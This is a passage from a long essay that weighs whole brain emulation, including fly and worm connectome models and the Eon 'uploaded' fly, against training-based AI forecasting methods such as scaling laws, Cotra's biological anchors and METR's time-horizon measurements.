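The worm's history is strong evidence that wiring alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that copying cannot work, because for most of those forty years nobody could collect the other data. Biologists first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and they still record only about half of the neurons at once, partly because the worm squirms under the microscope. Few people have tried, either; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. This would supply the local rules that Sandberg and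 Bostrom said a copy needs, but it would take thousands of hours of experiments, and nobody has done it yet.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Two groups used models to test how much of the fly's behaviour follows from wiring of this kind.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled almost the whole brain and gave every neuron the same simple rule. Its charge rises or falls with incoming signals and steadily leaks away, and when the charge reaches a threshold the neuron fires and starts again:

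change in charge = incoming signals − leak

size of a signal = number of synapses between the two neurons × a constant

A signal counts as positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software had already predicted each neuron's type from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues had to fit only the constant, which they set so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

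They then stimulated the model's taste neurons, or the neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and noted which other neurons responded and which seemed necessary for feeding or grooming. They tested these predictions in living flies by recording neurons' activity and switching neurons on or off. The predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. A certain class of taste neurons also appeared to inhibit feeding in the model, and the experiments supported this.

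That is a remarkable result for a model with one fitted number, and it supports the advocates of emulation, because nobody had programmed in a theory of how flies decide to groom. But feeding and grooming are well-studied reactions that run fairly directly from a sense organ to a muscle. The model's neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them, unlike those of a living brain, which is always active. The model also lacks neuromodulators, so it can't represent the difference between a hungry fly and a full one. The 91% is also hard to judge without knowing how a cruder model would have scored on the same cases.

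Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, about 45,000 neurons in 721 repeating columns. They knew the connections but not how strong each type of connection was or how quickly each type of cell responded. They set these values by training the model on clips from an animated film, rather than by measuring them, until it could estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in the scene. The trained model's cells behaved like their counterparts in real flies. Some responded to brightening and others to darkening, and two well-known types responded most strongly to movement in particular directions. When the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the model did much worse.

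This training was possible only because people already knew what the circuit was for. Lappalainen and colleagues started with the wiring and what Marr called the computation, and used them to work out the properties of the circuit's parts.

The best result from young zebrafish also involves a well-understood circuit. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem, including the integrator that holds the eyes in place, and set the strength of each connection from its share of the synapses. Their simple model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish. Bechtel and Shagrir used the integrator as their example of a circuit that scientists understand at all of Marr's levels. Modellers may need that understanding to build a good model, or they may choose such circuits because nobody could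 tell whether a model of any other circuit was right. Either way, the successes so far are little evidence about whether a circuit that nobody understands can be copied.

The newest fly map is larger, with 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced the map in October 2025, and journals published it on 3 September 2026. It joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, through an intact neck, so researchers can trace a signal from the eyes to the legs.

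The map shows that small changes in wiring can change behaviour. Male and female flies court and fight differently, yet just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form from the female version. Because those neurons have many connections, 12% of the male brain's neurons are wired somewhat differently. A copy with errors in 5% of its neurons might therefore behave quite differently from the original fly, if those neurons were important to its behaviour.

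### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered next to it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and millions of people saw the claim.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that followed within days, is much more careful. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model calculates how the activity spreads, and the program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. Two of the neurons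 it reads steer, another sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

A separate body model, NeuroMechFly, controls the individual leg movements, which the brain model does not compute. NeuroMechFly uses controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord does much of this work, but Eon did not simulate it. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates the senses and how sharply each burst of firing turns the body, and they admit that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. They also fed the output of Lappalainen's visual model into the brain model, but they call the resulting activity "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

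The sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it argues that a body already able to balance, walk and groom will turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, so a random-number generator might do as well as a brain. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation concludes that testers have to judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, not by whether it reaches the food.

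Eon could have answered part of this with a simple control, by shuffling the connections in the brain model, leaving everything else alone and running the demonstration again. If the fly had still cleaned itself and found the banana, the connectome could not have been responsible. Eon's post reports no such comparison. The brain model probably did help to choose between behaviours, because Shiu and colleagues had tested the taste and grooming pathways it used in living flies. But that evidence dates from 2024, and putting the model in a body added almost nothing to it.

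Eon concedes most of this in its post, calling the fly a research and demonstration platform and saying that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Eon's fly is a simulation, but Andregg defended the word "upload", telling The Verge that he thinks of uploading as a matter of levels rather than all or nothing. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload two years earlier, and so is any model that uses a real wiring diagram.

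Philip Shiu led the 2024 brain model, was on the team that built Eon's fly, and is one of the five people who wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. That report is the most thorough survey of the field, but its praise for his model is not independent.

### The cost of moving up to mammals

The table shows how far mapping and recording had got by late 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

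| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | all, in several animals | about half |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | about 80%, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | all, in both sexes | top third of the brain, cell by cell |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% | about 1 million |
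| Human | 86 billion | less than a ten-thousandth of 1% | about 100 per probe |

Most of these recordings come from calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to glow when they are active. For many neurons, the glow changes too slowly to show each firing. Nobody has individually recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In a mouse, scattered light limits microscopes to roughly the outer millimetre of the brain, and in people, surgeons can insert only a few probes during an operation. Mapping doesn't have these limits, because technicians can work on a dead brain for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to stay ahead of recording, so scientists will have wiring diagrams of mammalian brains long before they can watch one work.

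The largest detailed mouse map, by a consortium called MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images fill more than a thousand terabytes. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse. Software traced the cells, but by January 2025 people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons.

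The largest human sample is about the same size, a piece of cortex that surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the share of the brain it represents, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so:

1.05 ÷ 1,200,000 = 0.0000009, or about 0.00009%

The larger figure is therefore about right, and is exact if the sample is 1 cubic millimetre and the brain is 1,400 cubic centimetres. The smaller one is nearly a hundred times too low, apparently because someone wrote the fraction, one millionth, and added a percentage sign. Even the correct figure overstates how much had been reliably mapped, because people had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells when the map came out.

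The storage needed for brain images grows in proportion to the brain's volume. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, and images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Compression software can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the human total to around 20 million terabytes.

Money is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost:

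86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

The United States government spends less than that in a year. A mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, which a large international project could afford.

For mammals, $100 may be far too low. Their neurons are bigger and branch in more complicated ways, so tracing software makes more mistakes that people have to correct. The male fly took 44 person-years of work, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 hours a year. In the human sample, an expert needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron, even though surgery had cut these neurons short. At $30 an hour, that is more than $105 per neuron for checking alone. But about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny, so they may cost less. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that checking accounts for more than 95% of a project's cost, but they also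 say that the latest software makes only a tenth as many errors of some kinds and could make checking cost about as much as taking the images.

The price of mapping a neuron fell by a factor of 165 from 1986 to 2025, or a factor of ten every 17 or 18 years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of just over one cent per neuron, which means a further drop by a factor of 8,600. At the same rate, that would happen in about 2094. But this trend is a line through two points from two different animals, and one good piece of software could make the price fall faster. The date is also only for the wiring diagram, which the worm's history suggests is not enough.

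### Markram's ten years

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that he and his colleagues could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He was then leading the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was simulating a small piece of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which he had helped to found, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter protesting its aims and management, and he soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed atlases of the brain and a set of shared computing tools called EBRAINS, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

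The Blue Brain Project carried on separately. A version of its model published in 2024, five years after Markram's deadline, had 4.2 million simulated rat neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. Nobody had traced the connections. The team placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the overall numbers matched those in real rats. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, a critic, pointed out that the result was realistic only statistically. For that reason, Markram's failure isn't a direct test of Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, which starts with a scan of a particular brain. It is still an example of a leading expert missing a date he had given confidently before anyone had the data the job required.

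Lu and colleagues have since simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of graphics chips, so computing power was not the main problem. Nobody had a map of the brain's synapses, so the simulation matches a human brain in size but in little else. The cost of mapping makes emulation less likely to jump suddenly from simple animals to people, which Sandberg and Bostrom had warned might happen. Even if somebody emulated a fly tomorrow, scanning a human brain would still take years and probably trillions of dollars, and a project that large would be difficult to miss.

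### Finding a mistake without knowing what the parts are for

Suppose engineers do all this, switch on their copy of a human brain, and it has a seizure or lies still. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, argues that uploading without reverse engineering is possible in principle but would fail at this point in practice. He thinks the first copy will contain errors, and that engineers who don't know what the parts are for will not be able to find them.

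The same seizure in a simulated brain could come from a wrong constant in the rule for one type of synapse, an unknown neuropeptide, or a million badly traced fibres. A mechanic who knows that a fuel pump should deliver fuel can test the pump, but someone who has only a perfect drawing of every part can't tell which one is failing. The people who copied the 6502 chip had a great advantage in finding mistakes because they knew how a processor runs a program.

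If Byrnes is right, functional understanding has to come before a working emulation, and anyone who had that understanding could probably use it to write an AI program directly, without scanning a brain. Brain copying would then not avoid the need for Deutsch's missing idea, and human-level AI would probably first arrive some other way.

The best reply is that engineers can use recordings of what neurons do without understanding what each neuron is for. They can present the same sounds and pictures to the copy and to a living brain, find the first neuron in the copy whose activity differs, and adjust it until it matches. BAAIWorm's builders adjusted the model's synapses in much this way.

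Wang and colleagues (2025) have taken the approach furthest in mammals, with what Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford calls a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex. They recorded about 67,000 neurons for a total of 900 minutes while mice watched films. They then trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the film, the mouse's movements and the size and position of its pupils, without having to specify what any neuron was for. The network could predict how the neurons would respond to films not used in training. The researchers could also reuse its central part, which they had trained on eight mice, for new mice by retraining the outer parts.

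The network's connections don't correspond to the mouse's, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation. It could still help engineers find errors in an emulation. If a scanned copy of the same piece of cortex behaved oddly, they could use the network to estimate what each neuron should have been doing.

However, a model can match recordings and still be wrong, because its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others that always fire together, and their combined effect is 12. A recording cannot show whether the strengths are 5 and 7 or 2 and 10. A model with the wrong strengths will match perfectly until one of the two neurons fires alone. To find the right strengths, researchers have to interfere, for example by silencing one of the neurons. They can do that in worms and flies, but not cell by cell across a living human brain.

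Researchers also need a lot of recordings, even for a worm with about 300 neurons. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues used the rate at which more data improved predictions to estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

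A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, shows how researchers tend to repair brain models at present. In 2020, its builders matched the model's firing rates to those of real neurons. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues checked the flow of electric current through the layers of the cortex and found that the model got it wrong. They fixed this by changing the strengths of some connections and adding feedback connections. The recordings revealed the mistake, as Byrnes's critics would expect, but the researchers also had to decide what to add, and could draw on decades of work on how the visual system is organised.

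For a human brain, the reply depends on learning from small animals first. If scientists could measure everything in worms, flies and fish, they might find rules for predicting what a neuron or synapse does from how it looks and which molecules it contains. They could then apply those rules to a human scan without recording the person's brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy, which needs only component understanding. But nobody knows whether such rules exist, or whether rules from a fly would hold for a person.

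### A result that would decide it

Researchers could run Sandberg and Bostrom's experiment with worms, which can learn to associate a smell with food. They could train ten worms to approach one smell and ten to approach another, scan all twenty, and give the scans to engineers who did not know which worm had learned what. The engineers would build a copy of each worm and see which smell the copy approached. If they were only guessing, they would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts, and at least eighteen right about once in 5,000. Even at $1,000 per neuron, the scans would cost only about $6 million. Scanning a whole fly brain at $100 per neuron would cost around $14 million.

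A copy could still pass this test if it reproduced the memory and little else, so the Carboncopies Foundation would also want to see the right activity inside the copy. In a fly, for example, a ring of neurons acts as a compass, and a patch of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. A faithful copy should develop this patch without being programmed to, and should lose it when researchers silence the copy's versions of the neurons that a living fly needs to produce it. The engineers would have to make their predictions before the experiments on living flies, and their copy would have to outperform a second one with the same body but shuffled wiring.

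A working copy of a fly's brain would not settle the argument with Byrnes if the engineers had relied on what is already known about smell or the fly's internal compass. The first copy will almost certainly fail, and how the engineers repaired it would be the deciding evidence. Two teams could attempt the repair, one using only measurements of individual neurons and synapses from other flies of the same species, and the other using everything known about what each circuit does. If the first team's copy passed the same tests as the second's, understanding the components would be enough to copy a brain of 140,000 neurons, and Byrnes would need a reason why human brains are different. If the first team was stuck for years on faults that the second fixed quickly, a predicted date for whole brain emulation would have to include the time it takes to work out what the parts of a human brain are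 for.

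## The case that AI can be built and forecast without a theory

Most AI developers have not waited for a theory of the mind or a scan of a brain. They write a program with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters, and set it a task that a computer can score, such as predicting the next word of a text. The computer adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody decides what the values should be or can fully explain afterwards why they work. The developers therefore have complete component understanding of the program but very little functional understanding.

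People who expect human-level AI to arrive this way argue against the sceptic that training can produce intelligence nobody understands, and that forecasters can track progress by measuring what the programs do. If only the first claim is true, training could produce human-level AI and still take everyone by surprise.

### Machines older than their theories

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824, and physicists worked out modern thermodynamics only around 1850. In between, engineers greatly improved the engines because they could measure the results. From 1811 the mines of Cornwall circulated monthly reports of each engine's "duty", the weight of water it could lift one foot on a bushel of coal. By the mid-1840s the average duty had roughly quadrupled.

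A forecaster with those reports could have predicted next year's engines fairly well without any theory of heat. But if the engines had kept improving at the same rate, by the early twentieth century they would have been doing more work than the energy in their coal allowed. Predicting where the improvement had to stop required thermodynamics. The comparison with AI also slightly overstates the case for doing without theory, because seventeenth-century experimenters had already shown that air exerts pressure, and Newcomen used that pressure to push his piston down.

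Aspirin was also used for decades before anyone could explain it. A chemist at Bayer made it in a pure form in 1897, and in 1971 John Vane explained how it relieves pain. Patients could tell that their headaches had gone without knowing why. However, the chemists were modifying an old remedy, and a drug only has to adjust a body that already works. Aspirin also doesn't show that an invention's arrival can be forecast without a theory, since nobody in 1850 could have said when it would come.

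Critics of Deutsch point out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Evolution is a poor precedent for building AI partly because it was slow. A less obvious problem is that even if only one planet in a trillion ever produced intelligent life, its inhabitants would find that blind search had succeeded there. We therefore know from our own case that such a search can work, but we can infer little about how much searching it usually takes.

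### Sutton's lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training programs by reward, drew on 70 years of AI research in a short essay that AI developers often cite. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the most effective methods have been general ones that use ever more computing, "and by a large margin". Sutton says researchers keep missing this because the computing they can afford hardly changes over the few years a project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what they know about chess or grammar. But as computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it soon overtakes theirs.

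In *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak writes that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed this pattern. Matuschak adds that researchers find the lesson unappealing because solving a problem through their own understanding of it is more satisfying.

Sutton's second point, in a passage that *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He says that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build in only the methods by which a program can discover such things for itself. If he is right, Allen and Greaves were waiting for a theory that would never be finished and that nobody needs. But somebody still has to invent those methods, and Deutsch could accept Sutton's point and say that the missing idea is one of them.

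The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson keeps proving right, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to apply. Sutton's four cases all have a quick and clear score, which much intellectual work lacks. A chess program wins or loses within hours, while the founder of a company may wait ten years to learn whether a decision was good. Sutton also picked his cases knowing how they had turned out. Sutton himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he thought large language models were a dead end.

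### Predictable error, unpredictable ability

Sutton's lesson gives no dates. The most promising way to get them came from the discovery that a program's error falls along a regular curve as developers use more computing to train it. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a rule of this kind, called a scaling law, for language models:

error = a constant × (computing used in training)^−0.05

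The error here is roughly how surprised the model is, on average, by the next word of a text it hasn't seen. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. Halving it takes about a million times as much computing, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. On a graph whose axes both go up in powers of ten, the rule is a straight line. (It cannot continue to zero, since no one can predict other people's words perfectly, and later versions add a floor.)

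Developers can therefore train several small models, fit a line to their errors, and extend it to a model they have not built. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Its engineers did not have to know whether the error would fall because GPT-4 learned grammar, chemistry or the plots of novels.

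A language model's error in predicting the next word does not measure how well it could do a job such as a lawyer's. The error is an average over all the words in a text, most of which are easy to predict. The same improvement in that average could come from getting slightly better at punctuation or from learning to spot the flaw in an argument.

Even a perfectly smooth improvement in small steps can produce a jump in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another:

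| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A forecaster who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a lot of it. Tracking the individual steps would reveal the improvement earlier, but predicting when a system will complete the task also requires knowing how many steps it has and how reliable each must be. Nobody knows either for the full range of intellectual work. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that some abilities remained hard to predict, even though the model's error was not hard to predict.

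### From a brain's computing to a year

If forecasters knew how much computing it takes to train human-level AI, they could estimate the year when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to get that figure from biology in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). A biological anchor is an estimate of the computing needed, based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution. Her forecast was strictly for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that her method treats computing as the main bottleneck and uses it as a measurable proxy for the date.

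She considered six anchors. One was the amount of computation it took for human brains to evolve, and another was the amount a single brain performs while a person grows up. She gave most weight to the three that assume developers will train a neural network comparable to a brain.

Cotra's central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She allowed the network ten times as many, 10¹⁶, because she judged present designs to be somewhat cruder than the brain. Existing networks do between one and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. From how fast people speak, read and react, she guessed that the network would process between one input every ten seconds and ten a second. These ranges imply that it would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

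A bigger network needs more training examples, and a scaling law gives a rough estimate of how many more. The last quantity is how long each example takes, which Cotra calls the horizon length. This is how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. It is a second or less for predicting a word and at most a few minutes for a customer-service call, but it might be years for abilities that natural selection shaped over whole lifetimes. Cotra said the horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty.

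Multiplying these gives the training requirement. To keep the sum simple, suppose the network needs 10¹⁵ examples, about three per parameter, and each lasts one second:

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples = 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵ = 10³¹

If each example lasts 10⁷ seconds (about four months), the answer is 10³⁸. These are close to the lowest and highest medians Cotra gave for brain-like networks.

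The most advanced language model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the easier requirement was 10⁸ times as large. Forecasters measure progress towards it in "effective computing", which counts both extra computing and better methods that get more out of the same computing. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, by the reckoning of Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. At a constant rate, the wait would be:

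log(10⁸) ÷ log(3.6) = 8 ÷ 0.556 = 14.4 years

That gives 2034. The table repeats the calculation for harder requirements and for the faster growth that Alexander reports actually occurred, 10.7-fold a year.

| Operations needed for training | 3.6-fold growth a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's own dates were later than most of these, partly because she expected spending to eventually grow more slowly and gave some weight to anchors that required more computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

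The narrow spread of dates in the table's first column is a better reply to the sceptic than any single date. The targets in the first and last rows differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates differ by only 13 years, because under exponential growth a huge error in the target produces a modest error in the year. This works only while the growth lasts. If effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year until 2030 and only 1.5-fold a year after that, the date for 10³⁸ would slip from 2035 to 2057.

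### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that no refinement of this method can work. He makes his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with a series of forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who studied the retina in the 1980s, estimated that a brain does 10¹³ operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, very close to his forecast, but the human-level AI he had also predicted for about 2010 did not arrive.

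Later forecasters said that Moravec had chosen the wrong biological quantity. One estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ computing operations. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky thinks all these approaches share a mistake, which he illustrates with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would infer that human-level AI was due once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computing in completely different ways, and that the computing comparison seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

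In his account, the date human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

The comparison with energy is not quite fair. The scaling laws show that adding computing reliably lowers a network's error, whereas giving a computer more electricity than it needs achieves nothing. Progress therefore depends at least partly on computing. But this shows only that more computing helps, and gives no reason to expect the amount needed for human-level AI to be anywhere near what a brain uses.

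Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, had already offered a more modest defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI will take to arrive. If brute-force training of a brain-sized network would work, then by the time a company can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper route. This argument doesn't require anyone to foresee the cheaper route.

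The limit holds only if brute force would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Experiments can settle this disagreement. The evidence since 2021 favours Karnofsky, because larger descendants of GPT-3 have gone far beyond it. But developers also changed how they train these models, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim.

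### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

By 2026 most people in the field thought the 2052 forecast was too late. According to Alexander, Cotra's largest error was in how fast methods improve. She had relied mainly on a study of programs that classify photographs, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She assumed that for transformative AI it would halve only every two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores. The methods behind leading AI systems actually improved about threefold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold under her assumption. Over six years, that difference compounds to (3.0 ÷ 1.3)⁶, or about 150-fold.

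Cotra had warned that this was the part of her model she had studied least. A later version of the model gave 2043, but when the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers turns a poor forecast into a plausible one. But the new forecast is plausible only in the sense that it agrees with what many people now expect, and it has not yet been tested.

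*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a chain of estimates is useful when each is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Five such errors would typically leave the answer wrong by less than a factor of five. This cancelling does not help if one of the estimates is a guess about something nobody understands. The reply points out that more than 90% of the computing in Cotra's evolution anchor took place in nematode worms, which had no bearing on how people came to be intelligent. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because removing them leaves the model's dates almost unchanged. The reply argues that the method is still unreliable, because an estimate so detached from its subject should cast doubt on the others produced by the same process.

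They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of approach has happened. Since 2024 developers have made models much more capable by letting them work through a problem at length before answering, which uses computing power to answer each question as well as to train the model. According to the reply, this is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it is too small to qualify, and a commenter on the reply adds that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person. Either way, Yudkowsky correctly identified the growth of knowledge as the term that forecasters could not graph, and that term was the reason Cotra's dates were wrong.

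In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she now thought AI would transform the world once it could automate most AI research, which is easier than doing nearly everything a remote worker does. By early 2026, she expected AI to be better than the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, a summary of an interview. That is harder than what she forecast in 2020, so her view has changed by more than the twenty-year difference between the two forecasts suggests.

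### Measuring the systems themselves

Newer forecasts are mostly based on what AI systems can do rather than on the brain. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, where Cotra now works. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the systems' success rate falls as tasks get longer. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

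METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by other groups put the recent doubling time at about four months.

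Forecasters can get a date by extending the line. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calculates that if time horizons double every 170 days, AI would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks in about four years. It suggests that AI might then begin to speed up AI research substantially, but does not express much confidence in extending the line that far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses time horizons to estimate how much effective computing an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Cotra based her estimate of the computing needed on the brain instead.

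The choice of trend makes a large difference to the forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, around 170 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would take 11 months at 89 days per doubling, or two years at 196 days.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Even if everyone agreed on a doubling time of four months, that range alone would put the wait between five and twenty months. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had estimated the human time rather than measured it. In May METR said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above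 16 hours, and it gave Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Cotra doubts that the scale would mean much for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide up a year-long project, so the project may be better seen as many shorter tasks. If so, an AI that could reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any length by giving pieces to copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well can itself take months.

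Her own forecasts give a sense of how predictable these measures are over a few months. On 14 January 2026, she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. She also predicted in the January post a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests. The top score was then 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. In September, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model 167, so that forecast is nearly on course.

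The index stays smooth partly because of how Epoch AI constructs it. A statistical model uses the results to estimate each test's difficulty and each system's ability, so new, harder tests can be placed on the same scale as old ones. But the units are arbitrary. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and a forecaster can extend the trend line to 200 with some confidence, but nobody can say whether human-level AI would score 180 or 400.

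Scores on individual tests can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI system was 0.5%. Under comparable conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. In March, nobody could have predicted the September score from a trend on this test, because there was none.

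### What the tests measure

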